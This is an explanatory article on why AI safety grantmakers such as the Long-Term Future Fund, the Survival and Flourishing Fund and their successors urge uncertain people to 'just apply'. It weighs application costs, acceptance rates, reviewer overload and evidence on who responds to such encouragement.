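# "Just apply": grantmakers' advice to aspiring AI safety researchers unsure about seeking funding

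## Who tells people to "just apply", and why?

AI safety grantmakers often give the advice "just apply" to people who want funding but doubt they would get it. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Small philanthropic grants fund much of this work, such as six months' salary for someone moving into the field or start-up money for a new organisation. Grantmakers choose mainly among the applications they receive, so people who decide not to apply rule themselves out before anyone has looked at their idea. Most of the funders who give this advice have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good, and particularly to its longtermist branch, which gives heavy weight to humanity's distant future.

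Much of the advice comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was part of EA Funds, a family of charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The LTFF made small grants from 2017, in its later years mostly for AI safety, and announced its closure in summer 2026. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, the fund manager Linch (2023) put the 2022 total at about 250 grants worth roughly $10 million. A handful of fund managers, usually part-time, made the decisions. In late 2020 they scored each application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and funded those that averaged 2.5 or more. One enthusiastic manager could therefore get a project funded even if most colleagues scored it below the bar. For example, one score of 5 and three of 2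 average 2.75.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes larger grants, mostly to organisations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies most of the money and leaves the choice of grants to a method called the S-process. Several evaluators rank the projects separately, and each funder then decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want the same project, they split its cost based on how much each is giving away. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the S-process has distributed over $100 million through the SFF and Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 round with a deliberately short application. On the website Manifund, people post proposals publicly. Any donor can fund one, as can a regrantor, who has a budget from a donor or the platform to grant on their own judgement.

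### What the grantmakers have told applicants

Someone from the Long-Term Future Fund gave this advice in almost exactly its usual wording during an online question-and-answer session held from 4 to 7 December 2020. A participant had asked what kinds of promising applicants often do not apply. The fund's respondent first mentioned shyness, saying that many people feel awkward asking for money and that effective altruists feel added pressure to ask whether they are the best use of it. Funders see it differently, the respondent said, because their job is to give out money and more applications let them make better grants. The respondent also told people who wrongly assume they are not good enough to "just apply, even if you don't think you'll get it".

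Jonas Vollmer, who then headed EA Funds and advised the LTFF but was not one of its managers, added a third group of people who assume that the fund is inflexible, such as by having a maximum grant size or a fixed deadline. He said the fund could often work around such constraints and had done so before.

People tell themselves they will apply once they have done one more thing, and another participant, worried about rejection, asked whether an early failure would count against a later attempt. The question compared two people submitting the same application, only one of whom had been rejected before. Asya Bergal, a fund manager who later chaired the LTFF, answered that the person with the earlier rejection would be "definitely more or equally likely" to get funding. This means that the rejection itself does no harm, not that resubmitting an unchanged proposal improves the odds.

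Bergal gave a more qualified version of this advice in 2022, while answering questions about a fellowship for university group organisers run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. The programme had no official waiting period after a rejection, but the team would generally not reconsider applicants within three months unless they pointed to a significant change. Bergal still told people not to hold off on applying, since an extra month would make no difference to the outcome for the vast majority.

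Adam Gleave, an AI researcher who was also an LTFF manager in 2020, told the same session that the fund was definitely limited by its pool of applications. Gleave wanted to hear even from people who already had good jobs. Suppose the fund would gladly pay someone $80,000 a year to do a piece of work independently, and a university pays that person $50,000 to do it. By Gleave's reasoning, the fund should be happy to cover the missing $30,000, as long as the applicant has a good plan for it. (The figures are illustrative; Gleave put the rule in general terms.) The money might buy a proper home office or free up time spent on chores. Gleave also encouraged these people to apply even if they didn't expect to succeed, because many underestimate what their time is worth.

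Gleave was keen for the fund to approach more promising people itself, by publishing project ideas and prompting particular people to apply. But Gleave was hesitant to fund anyone who had not applied, because the form took little effort and declining to fill it in even after a prompt was a bad sign. People who wanted a grant could therefore hardly avoid applying.

Some people stayed away because of publicity. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published payout reports describing its grants and often the reasons for them. In the report on its late-2020 round, the managers wrote that they had heard these descriptions might discourage people, and they encouraged anyone in that position to apply anyway. *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021) recorded 27 grants worth $1.65 million since November, compared with $1.4 million in all of 2020, and two referrals to private funders.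 EA Funds then made public reports optional. Bergal explained that several people had said they were not applying because of the reports. Some feared for their job prospects, and someone asking for money for mental health support might not want that widely known. Bergal judged that funding more people was worth the loss of transparency. This is better evidence that some people want funding but don't apply than the remarks about shyness, because the fund had heard from such people and dropped the requirement that had put them off.

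In 2021 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and LTFF manager, tried to reach people who were not planning to apply to anyone. Hubinger's offer, *You can talk to EA Funds before applying*, invited private messages from anyone with an idea for using money to help the long-term future, and several managers at EA Funds joined in. Hubinger's reason was that many grants worth making never crossed the fund's desk, because potential applicants found the managers intimidating or did not realise that their idea was one the fund would support. The examples were things Hubinger was often excited about and rarely saw:

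- savings to cushion a move into a longtermist career;
- money to save time in an existing longtermist job;
- support for a project that the applicant might drop for a different one halfway through;
- an ambitious plan that would cost more than the LTFF's usual grants.

A list in the thread of people whom EA Funds could support included high-school students and people with no academic credentials.

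A guest fund manager at the LTFF later gave figures for the first of those examples, in reply to someone hesitating to move into alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The manager wrote that the fund was often "pretty excited" about grants of around six months at 70% of what the person could earn in industry, with further support if the work went well. The discount was meant to deter people who only wanted the money, but it was negotiable. Someone who could make $300,000 elsewhere would probably get less than 70%, while someone whose alternative paid $50,000 might get the full amount or more. One reader replied that the LTFF had been on a list of places to try, but that they had been unsure whether such trial grants still existed. That reader lacked information more than confidence, so a plain description of what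 the fund paid for helped.

Michael Aird, a guest manager at the sister EA Infrastructure Fund, gave similar advice in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*. He recommended getting some feedback from people less busy than the grantmakers and then just applying.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who had served as an SFF evaluator in the previous round, encouraged charities to apply in early 2022, while stressing that he had no official capacity. He thought the odds were remarkably good because there was a lot of money and a shortage of known worthy causes. His main argument was that the S-process requires only one excited evaluator. If a funder gives weight to an evaluator who ranks a project near the top, the project can get money even if everyone else ranked it low. The panel also changes from round to round, so he advised charities with an unusual theory of impact to try more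 than once. The prospect of new evaluators is a stronger reason to reapply than Bergal's assurance that the LTFF's managers would not hold a rejection against anyone. However, Mowshowitz was addressing organisations. The SFF round required a registered US non-profit to receive the money, which ruled out the lone researcher whom Hubinger and the guest manager had in mind.

Manifund lists Gleave and Hubinger among the people on its site, but its invitation to apply is implicit in its design, since anyone can post a proposal without waiting for a funding round. A shy applicant may find this harder than writing to a fund, because everyone can see the request and whether anyone funds it.

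### Why a funder wants applications from people who expect rejection

These statements reflect an approach that its followers call hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants will achieve little because it expects a few to achieve enough to make up for the rest. Gleave described the LTFF as willing to back projects that would probably not work out. Employers are rightly more cautious, Gleave argued, because firing people damages morale and probation takes up supervisors' time, so people who might turn out very well or very badly often do not get hired. A grant lets such a person build a portfolio. In the Long-Term Future Fund session, Bergal applied this reasoning to newcomers, arguing that paying a smart person to test their fit for AI safety is a good use of money. If the person proves good at it, the fund has in a sense bought a lifetime of research. Bergal therefore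 set a lower bar for such tests than for project proposals from people already known to the fund.

If a few grants produce most of the value, a fund loses far more by missing one of them than by reading a weak application. Suppose, using invented figures, that reading a doubtful application takes $300 worth of a manager's time, and that one in a hundred leads to a grant worth $100,000 more than whatever else the money would have bought. A hundred applications then cost $30,000 to read and bring in $100,000, so the fund should invite them. If only one in a thousand leads to such a grant, the fund spends $300,000 on reading to gain the same $100,000, and the invitation is a mistake. The argument therefore depends on who responds to the encouragement, and Gleave warned in 2020 that indiscriminate outreach could overwhelm the reviewers.

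The funders had little evidence that they were missing good projects. When asked whether the fund was too cautious, Gleave was not aware of any rejected application that had turned out to be really good, but had not checked systematically and would only have heard about those that someone else funded. Projects that were never submitted are even harder to trace. The managers relied on their view of how value is distributed across projects and on the reasons people gave them for not applying.

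Grantmakers who encourage people to apply are not necessarily generous when judging applications. Gleave assumed that most projects would do nothing for the long-term future, and wanted significant evidence before believing that a particular project was an exception. The managers were also wary of projects that could do harm, such as clumsy approaches to policymakers that make them less willing to listen the next time. Gleave estimated that this concern affected fewer than a tenth of decisions. It matters more for deciding what to fund than for deciding who should apply, since a reviewer can always reject a risky proposal.

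EA Funds gave a further reason in 2026, when it launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) to cover most of the LTFF's scope. In much early-stage funding, the funder decides what ought to exist and then looks for someone to build it. This works for ideas somebody already has, but open applications also find projects that nobody thought to request, and EA Funds expects these to make up a meaningful share of its best grants. The claim is stronger than Gleave's, because active outreach cannot replace open applications if the funder does not know what to look for. EA Funds' expectation is still a forecast, which TAIF's own grants will test.

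EA Funds also argued in the launch post that funding affects how many people try to start something. Founders usually have to choose between a safe job and months of uncertain fundraising, and whether a pilot runs often depends on a first grant of $25,000. EA Funds expects new AI wealth to bring far more philanthropic money into the field, and thinks there are too few organisations to absorb it. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that this wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes.

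### Where applicants stand since the LTFF closed

When the LTFF began in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety. By 2026, several ran high-volume programmes, including grants for career changes. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gave three reasons for closing it, speaking for himself and not for every manager. First, he doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending the coming billions well. He cared more about the field's ability to notice important ideas that others underrate, and thought full-time grantmakers had too little contact with the work itself to learn to spot them. Second, he and his colleagues had other projects that seemed more valuable to them. Third, legal and institutional friction meant that grants to individuals and for-profit companies, or for work close to policy, took disproportionate time and created risks for CEA.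 Parikh found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit what CEA could handle.

Despite this friction, Parikh wanted to preserve a well-known place where people could apply at any time without an introduction. But the friction meant that Vollmer's 2020 promise of flexibility held only in part. The fund could adjust deadlines and amounts, but the unusual grants that its lead liked best were getting harder to make.

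The managers retired the LTFF's name because they thought its record reflected particular people's judgement, which a new team had yet to match. Gleave's and Hubinger's advice about what the fund's managers preferred calls for the same caution, because those people no longer run it. Their remarks about shyness and self-doubt don't depend on who reads the application, because they concern the applicants.

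Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs TAIF full-time, and Parikh advises it. Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new idea can apply at any time. Grants will typically be below $150,000, and EA Funds expects those above $300,000 to be rare. TAIF focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance, and will support work on biological or nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI, so its scope is narrower than the LTFF's was on paper. It started with a seed grant of about $1 million, roughly a quarter of what the LTFF had left.

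The managers kept control of the other three-quarters, about $2.8 million, and planned to spend it mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that uses the S-process. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager since before the 2020 session, started the platform in 2026. The LTFF expected the first round to pay out between $15 million and $25 million, from funders including Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, with further rounds about every three months and applications open in between. Individuals, for-profit companies and organisations outside the United States can apply, and applicants don't need charitable status. Mowshowitz's argument about the single excited evaluator therefore now applies to the independent researchers whom the SFF's rules excluded in 2022.

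People with a live LTFF application who agreed to share it with other funders do not need to reapply, because the managers passed nearly all such applications to Lightcone Commons. New applicants to TAIF can expect slower answers in its first months. EA Funds declined to publish target response times at launch but promised figures in a later quarterly report. The first report is due before the end of 2026.

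## Is it worth applying when the chances are low?

People who doubt they will get an opportunity can spend a long time deciding whether to try for it. Michael and Akash, in *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, argued that this is usually a mistake. The first form for a job, grant or degree often takes only 30 to 120 minutes, and thinking about whether to fill it in can easily take longer. (Michael is Michael Aird, the former guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund.)

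They also argued that people are bad at predicting which offers they will get. In 2019 Aird applied for about 20 very different roles and received two offers, both for work that had not looked like a good fit. One organisation changed what it was looking for to suit him. It turned out that he would happily have taken either job, so deciding beforehand which roles he wanted would mostly have wasted time. This is one person's experience, though, and people who apply this widely and hear nothing back are less likely to write a post recommending it.

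Applying doesn't commit anyone to accepting. Since most applicants get turned down, Michael and Akash would put off deciding whether to accept until an offer arrives, or at least until the employer sets a work test that takes many hours. They still thought it worth spending time on broader choices, such as which fields and kinds of employer to aim for.

They suggested about 20 applications a year for people looking for work and about five for people who expect to stay where they are. Fifty is probably too many. Aird admitted that the numbers felt "pretty made up" and came mostly from his own habits. Still, they put a limit on the advice to "just apply". At two hours per form, 20 applications take about one working week a year. One reader had planned to object that applying takes a lot of time, but agreed after seeing the numbers.

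Applying also makes less sense when the applicant is unlikely to say yes. Michael and Akash guessed that employers would be glad to hear from anyone with a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of taking the job. In *When in doubt, apply*, Agarwalla (2022) was stricter, advising people to skip jobs they have less than a 25% chance of accepting. Applying can also commit people a little if they hate disappointing others, because they find it hard to withdraw halfway through.

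The argument fits jobs better than grants. Job applicants often do work tests and interviews, which teach them something about the work even if they fail. A commenter who recruited for Open Philanthropy had also helped several unsuccessful applicants find jobs elsewhere. A grant application is often just a form followed by a decision. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the LTFF received 825 applications in the 11 months to March 2024 and passed at least two to other funders. So the main reason to apply for a grant is the chance of getting the money.

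### How long an application takes

In the 2020 Long-Term Future Fund session, Jonas Vollmer suggested that someone with a well-developed project spend 30 to 60 minutes on the application, and said that more polishing probably wouldn't help. When a participant remarked on how short that was, Vollmer raised the estimate to one to four hours. Aird later told EA Funds applicants to expect less than two hours, and mentioned grantees who had spent only ten minutes. For Lightspeed Grants, Habryka (2023), in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, estimated one to two hours, but warned that nervous applicants often spend much longer or keep putting it off.

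These are all estimates by people on the funders' side, none of whom timed any applicants. They also leave out the time spent planning the project. Whether that is part of the time spent applying depends on what the applicant would do otherwise. Someone who is going to run the project anyway needs a budget and a timetable even without applying, but all the planning time counts if the applicant came up with the project because a fund was open.

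A short form can also be hard to fill in. One of Michael and Akash's readers complained that EA organisations ask enormous questions at the first stage, which are more daunting the more a person has thought about them. The reader said they probably wouldn't get round to applying to Michael Aird's employer because they had no good answer to how they would spend $10 million to improve the long-term future.

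### Working out whether to apply

A simple rule compares the cost of applying with what the applicant can expect to gain:

*Apply if p × G > C*

Here *p* is the probability of getting the funding, *G* is how much better off the applicant would be with it than with their next-best option, and *C* is the value of the time and effort spent applying. Applying therefore breaks even when *p* equals *C* divided by *G*.

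In 2026 an AI safety fellowship that expected to accept about 3.5% of applicants gave them a calculator based on this rule. One of its examples is an early-career professional with a 10% chance. The fellowship pays £7,500, and the professional values its other benefits, such as contacts and research experience, at £10,000. Taking it means giving up £16,000 in salary. The net gain is £1,500, and a 10% chance of that is worth £150. If the professional's time is worth £60 an hour, a three-hour application costs £180 and loses £30 on average. A two-hour application costs £120 and gains £30. (The calculator also adds £10 for what people learn by applying, which changes neither answer.)

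The £10,000 is a guess, though. If the professional had guessed £11,000, the chance would be worth £250, which is £70 more than the cost of the three-hour application. Hardly anyone can value contacts and experience to within 10%, so the rule is no use for close cases. It is better for showing which factors matter. In another of the fellowship's examples, an undergraduate has only a 2% chance but would give up just £3,000 of part-time earnings. They value the other benefits at £8,000, so the net gain is £12,500 and the chance is worth £250. Applying takes four hours at £20 an hour, or £80, which leaves an expected gain of £170. The undergraduate has a fifth of the professional's chance but should gain more by applying because their alternative is worth so much less.

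One discouraged applicant objected that for people already making as many applications as they can manage, each new application replaces another, perhaps one with better odds, and that sending off many long shots is demotivating. The fellowship replied that people can include this in the value of their time, and that someone who finds applying extremely unpleasant might value it at £200 an hour. At that rate, the professional's two-hour application costs £400 for a chance worth £150. The formula still works with this adjustment, but it also means that people who dread applying can be right to skip the long shots.

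Grants and fellowships differ in ways that affect whether applying is worthwhile. A fellowship usually has a set number of places and a fixed stipend. The LTFF generally funded any application that met its standard, without explicitly considering how much money it had, so applicants competed less directly with one another. Grant applicants also propose their own project and budget, so they can ask for enough money to make the grant worth taking, but they have more planning to do.

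In an invented example, a researcher asks for $40,000 to live on during a six-month project, which is within the $10,000 to $150,000 range that EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives for typical grants. The researcher would otherwise earn $45,000 in a job but values the chance to try the work at $15,000, so getting the grant would leave them $10,000 better off. With a 20% chance of getting it, the expected gain is $2,000. Four hours on the form at $50 an hour cost $200, so applying is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. If the application also requires 30 hours of planning that the researcher would not otherwise have done, the cost rises to $1,700 and the break-even probability to 17%. Applying is therefore worthwhile for someone with a 10% chance if they already have a plan, but not if they have to spend 30 hours making one for this application.

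Applying is more attractive than this because the researcher can decline an offer. Suppose the researcher's other plans are so unsettled that, by the time an offer comes, the grant is equally likely to be $20,000 better or worse than the alternative. The researcher would accept only if the grant were better, so an offer is worth $10,000 on average, compared with zero if they had to accept. Michael and Akash's advice to decide about accepting later therefore makes most sense for people who don't yet know what else they will be doing.

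### How many applicants the LTFF funded

In 2020 Vollmer put the LTFF's acceptance rate at about 15% to 30%, excluding obvious rejections, which the fund later called desk rejections. These were mostly applications with little connection to the long-term future, such as requests from animal shelters. The fund published exact rates in some of its payout reports, including *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). In the 2023 question-and-answer session, Caleb Parikh reported more than 300 grants from more than 1,000 applications over the previous year or so.

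| Period | Without desk rejections | All applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (estimate) | 15–30% | – | Long-Term Future Fund |
| Late 2021 | 54% | – | Bergal and colleagues |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | – | roughly 30% | Linch |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% (159 of 672) | 19.3% (159 of 825) | Zhang and colleagues |

For someone with a relevant project, the rates that matter are those without desk rejections, which fell by more than half between late 2021 and 2023–24. A shortage of money was a large part of the reason. The LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022, when the funding available for longtermist projects shrank, and several more times as it ran short itself, until the bar peaked in about September 2023. That month Linch told applicants that the managers were holding proposals that cleared the old bar but not the new one, while they waited for donations or tried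 to interest other funders. Open Philanthropy then matched donations two to one, and by spring 2024 the bar was back to roughly its early-2023 level. A proposal that narrowly failed in September could therefore have succeeded unchanged six months later.

Acceptance rates also depend on the quality of the applications. The Future Fund, a short-lived EA funder, accepted only about 4% of applications in 2022, even though its bar was probably lower than the LTFF's in 2023. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how good a project has to be, and an even worse guide to any one person's chances.

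For people who already have a plan, this uncertainty may not matter much. The researcher in the invented example needs only a 2% chance of funding to justify spending four hours on the form, so applying would be worthwhile even for someone with a fifth of the average LTFF applicant's chance in 2023–24. But the odds may be worse at TAIF, the LTFF's successor. Its $1 million seed grant would pay for around 25 grants of the LTFF's average size, whereas the LTFF approved 159 in those 11 months. EA Funds hopes to raise significantly more.

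### What a rejection costs

An hourly rate accounts only crudely for the disappointment of rejection. Agarwalla, who had received about ten rejections from EA jobs and grants and about 100 from elsewhere, thought the EA ones can be harder to take because they come from the applicant's own community, which makes them feel more personal, and because the opportunities bring social standing as well as money. Agarwalla recommended having several backup plans and limiting the time spent on each application, partly because people who put more into one become more attached to it. Spending extra time on an application can therefore make a rejection more disappointing.

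During the 2023 session, someone asked what the managers would say to newer members of the community, who can find rejection very discouraging. Linch replied that the decisions were very hard and that the fund would probably keep getting some of them wrong, so people who were still excited about their project should carry on in their own time or look for money elsewhere. This is sensible advice for someone with savings or a flexible job, but less useful to someone who needed the grant to pay the rent.

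In principle, a rejection tells applicants something about how good their work is, but Michael and Akash thought that a single one tells them very little. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and that funders accept 40% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones. An applicant's chance of being strong then falls from 50% to 40% after one rejection, and to about 23% after three from funders who decide independently. Giving up after the first rejection would be premature, but ignoring a long run of them would be just as unwise.

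Applicants could learn more if funders gave reasons for their decisions. *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, by the founder of EA Romania, describes how frustrating many applicants find the lack of feedback. At a 2022 London conference, the founder went to the EA Infrastructure Fund's office hours to ask about a failed application, and met many others with the same complaint. But Linch (2022) concluded in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time, especially for rejected applicants. The LTFF once offered feedback more widely, but so many people asked for it that the fund cut back to cases where a manager particularly wanted to give it. By September 2023, Linch counted the lack of feedback among the things the LTFF did badly.

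The reasons for a rejection matter because they call for different responses. In 2020 Asya Bergal listed some recurring ones at the LTFF. Some applicants wanted to answer a question that Bergal thought unimportant. Others proposed a project that would be good only if done exceptionally well, and they had no track record in the area. The first group might need a new topic and the second might need experience, but without feedback neither can tell. In 2023, applicants like these might have needed only to wait until the fund had more money.

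Even a standard rejection letter can give useful feedback. ML4Good, which runs introductory AI safety courses, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicants, such as those who narrowly missed a place and those who are overqualified.

### What waiting costs

For many applicants, the wait is a much greater burden than the form. Habryka pointed out in 2023 that each application could bring weeks or months of uncertainty, so even a small experiment took months to get from idea to start. At the Long-Term Future Fund that September, the median wait for an answer was about a month, but the average was about two months because some people waited much longer. When the fund tried a fixed round in early 2025, it promised answers six weeks after the deadline and most of the money a month after that.

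Later that year, applicants waited much longer. EA Funds stopped processing new grants from 1 June to 31 July while it moved to CEA from Effective Ventures, the charity that had handled its legal and financial administration. It warned that it would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August. The managers kept evaluating applications during the pause, but nobody carried out the final checks or sent payments. When one applicant asked how likely they were to get an answer by mid-August, EA Funds could not give a probability.

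After the pause, the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund put registered US and UK charities ahead of everyone else, for what they called operational reasons. In a notice on *We fund outstanding projects focused on social impact*, EA Funds asked individuals to allow extra time, but the same page still advertised that applicants usually got their grants within 21 days. An independent researcher who applied on 10 May faced at least 12 weeks before EA Funds would process the grant, and then a place in the queue behind the charities. The 21-day figure would have led the researcher to expect an answer by the end of May.

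In the invented example, the researcher would lose $15,000 by turning down a $7,500-a-month job for two months while waiting for an answer, but the 20% chance of a grant was worth only $2,000. Someone in that position should take the job and keep the application open, if the employer would accept an early departure. Applying costs little mainly for people who can do other work while they wait.

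## Does the advice overload reviewers or distort who applies?

By late 2020 the LTFF had started advertising more, and its latest round brought in a record number of good applications. Adam Gleave counted an application as good if it scored at least 2.0, slightly below the 2.5 needed for funding. The round had 20% to 50% more of these than the long-term trend predicted, but they made up a smaller share of the total, which is why Gleave warned about indiscriminate outreach. The size of the increase is uncertain because scores were not directly comparable between rounds, and some of the extra good applications may have scored too low to be funded.

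### How the LTFF coped with growth

Applications to the fund rose about fourfold, from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, as Asya Bergal reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) when stepping down as chair. Grants rose from 34 to 263. The acceptance rate therefore rose from 16% to 30%, so the growth did not come mainly from proposals with no real chance of funding. But the managers may also have approved applications more readily while longtermist money was plentiful, until late 2022.

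The managers struggled to keep up. Most worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund alongside their main jobs. At 878 applications a year, or about 17 a week, spending an hour on each would have taken all the time that roughly two to six managers gave the fund. The fund could no longer promise to answer urgent requests in time, and a few applicants waited a very long time. Bergal, who had done the most to increase the number of applications, accepted a fair share of the blame.

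Bergal attributed the delays to several causes besides the volume of applications. The managers had no boss to hold them to their hours, and several left to concentrate on other work. She had also replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, so managers had to track many separate deadlines instead of planning for one busy stretch. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had financed a large EA fund, collapsed in late 2022. The collapse brought the LTFF more applications, made each decision harder, and left at least one manager overwhelmed.

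Application volume and staffing problems together made Bergal herself a bottleneck. By 2023 only one manager looked at most applications, and Bergal provided the second opinion. Even five minutes per application would have taken 73 hours of her time over the year, and new managers' assessments needed more checking than those of experienced managers. Hiring people she thought weaker made the bottleneck worse, because they sometimes wanted to reject a grant she considered really good, so she felt she had to read the full application herself.

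One former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, said that managers who were short of time relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions. This made applicants they already knew much more likely to get funding, and made the fund less likely to spot promising people from outside EA. If that is right, the self-doubting strangers whom "just apply" is meant to encourage lose the most when reviewers are rushed.

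Bergal still defended rolling applications, which she thought had greatly increased the Long-Term Future Fund's impact by bringing in projects that other funders could not reach. The fund nevertheless tried a fixed round again in early 2025 to reset its bar, give applicants predictable dates and make better use of its evaluators' limited attention. A round makes applications easier to compare, but evaluators still have to read them all. The fund deferred most of its existing promising applications to the new round and kept a fast track for urgent ones, which had to meet a substantially higher bar.

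TAIF, the fund's successor, has gone back to rolling applications but with full-time staff. When TAIF launched, EA Funds was recruiting a second full-time grantmaker, which suggests that EA Funds blamed the slow replies more on staffing than on open applications.

### What an extra application costs the reviewers

A reader of "Don't think, just apply!" by Michael and Akash thought the advice was right for most people, but suggested doing at least 15 minutes of research first to avoid flooding employers with applications. Michael Aird replied that worrying about reviewers' time does more harm than good, because a sensible process can reject a clearly bad application very quickly. He had seen people apply to EA Funds without knowing what it funded, but thought they had mostly wasted their own time. The reader then made a better argument, that even if each weak application takes little time,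 a large number of them leaves reviewers less time for the best ones, and any quick way of screening them will reject some good applications.

How much this matters depends on how quickly reviewers can decide. Michael and Akash's example of ten minutes was for an employer marking a two-hour work test. At ten minutes each, 100 extra applications would take about 17 hours, or roughly two to six weeks of one LTFF manager's time. At an hour each, they would take 100 hours, or 10 to 33 weeks. Five managers each working five hours a week could finish 17 hours of reviewing in under a week, but would need a month for 100 hours.

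Obvious rejections probably take less than ten minutes each. Borderline applications take much longer, and the SFF had trouble with these in 2026. Its evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described a "huge torrent of applications", with more than 200 left after a first filter, which allowed less than nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz was already familiar with many of the applicants and worked well beyond the 30 hours, but he still felt he had far too little time and thought the process was clearly breaking down.

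These applications had already passed a real filter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees a place in the main round only to applicants who have received a speculation grant, an early grant from someone with a budget for that purpose. More than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. So Aird may be right that hopeless applications are quick to reject, but plausible ones can still overwhelm reviewers, and people who are unsure whether they are good enough are likely to send plausible ones.

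Encouraging people to apply can be worthwhile even if it leads to more mistaken rejections. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund receives 100 applications, of which 30 are good, and wrongly rejects one good application in ten. It funds the other 27. After it encourages more people to apply, it receives 200, and its rushed reviewers wrongly reject two good ones in ten. To fund 27 again, it needs about 34 good applications, so the extra hundred must include at least four. A 20% rise in good applications, the low end of Gleave's estimate, would give it 36, of which it would fund about 29. If the extra hundred included only two good ones, it would fund about 26, fewer than before.

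Every extra application takes evaluators' time, so one option is to let them ignore some. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation Austin Chen published, Oliver Habryka called it "insane" that the SFF wanted every evaluator to read every application, when they could specialise in what they know. Someone involved in running the SFF's process later said that evaluators only have to skim them all. Habryka's own platform, Lightcone Commons, does not require evaluators to look at everything. Mowshowitz planned to leave out most projects outside his main areas. This saves a lot of time, but an odd project outside every evaluator's speciality might get no serious reading.

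### Who bears the cost of casting a wide net

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who had applied to the LTFF, the SFF and Lightspeed Grants, objected in 2023 to funders loudly encouraging everyone to apply. She argued that it makes work for evaluators and is bad for people with mediocre projects who will never get funding, because they use up their time so that the funder doesn't miss somebody else's project. The second objection applies even if a general call benefits the fund, because the benefit doesn't go to the applicants who lose their time. Under the break-even rule, people with almost no chance shouldn't apply, but "just apply" doesn't help them find out that they are in that group.

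Van Nostrand blamed part of the problem on the application forms. The LTFF and Lightspeed asked what impact a project would have on the world, and the SFF's question was even grander. Her own proposals were often narrow, such as testing vegans in EA for nutritional problems. She thought this was a good project, but it felt "small and sad" next to that question. She was tempted to exaggerate, and then to give up, because she did not want to lie. People also kept urging a friend of hers who organised community events to apply, but the friend liked organising for its own sake and felt uncomfortable justifying it as a way to prevent catastrophe.

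On this account, the form puts off modest people and rewards those who are happy to overstate their case, and more encouragement would not change that. Van Nostrand would instead drop the words "on the world", ask separately why applicants want to do the project and how it reduces risk, and let people the funder already trusts make some of the argument for them. A former grantmaker at Arnold Ventures, a large US philanthropy, agreed that such questions favour people who are good at bullshitting. Van Nostrand did not know how typical her experience was. A less daunting form will probably also attract more applications, including weak ones, a drawback she did not discuss.

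### Which people respond

People may hold back from applying because they underestimate their own ability or because they overestimate how good an applicant has to be. *When to Apply?* (Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni, 2021) models the decision using these two beliefs and tests the model on men and women. In one experiment, 1,502 online workers took a test and could then apply for a "promotion" to better-paid questions. Among those who were not told what score employers wanted, women put their chance of promotion at 39% on average and men at 48%. Part of the gap remained after the researchers controlled for actual scores and for how well people thought they had done, which suggests that the women also thought employers wanted a higher score than the men did.

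The researchers also ran an experiment on Upwork, a website for freelancers. They invited 1,083 people who had published a skills-test score to apply for one of two real jobs, one paying $70 and a harder one paying $150. Some freelancers saw only a general description of the experience wanted for the harder job. Others also saw a test score and an invitation to apply if they had reached it. Among women who had reached that score, 6% of those who saw only the description applied for the harder job, compared with 29% of those who also saw the invitation. Between 19% and 23% of qualified men applied for it, whichever version they saw. Unqualified people were less likely to apply for the harder job if they saw the invitation, and the total number of applications hardly changed.

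These percentages rest on small numbers. Only 18% of the 552 women were qualified, and the researchers divided them among three versions of the advertisement, so the increase from 6% to 29% represents a change from roughly two women to ten. In the experiment with the 1,502 online workers, stating the bar closed the gap in what qualified men and women expected, but had no clear effect on whether they applied. *Whether to Apply*, the later journal version, reports that clearer requirements led more qualified women to apply in both a controlled setting and the field, with mixed effects for men.

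None of these experiments involved grants, but they point to a weakness in the usual advice to "just apply, even if you don't think you'll get it", which doesn't explain what the bar is. A stated bar can encourage a qualified person who imagined a higher one and discourage an unqualified person who imagined a lower one. Sounding less demanding has a different effect. In a large trial by Abraham and Stein, described by Coffman and colleagues, an employer used gentler language and removed optional requirements. More people applied, but the women who applied were no longer significantly more skilled than the men.

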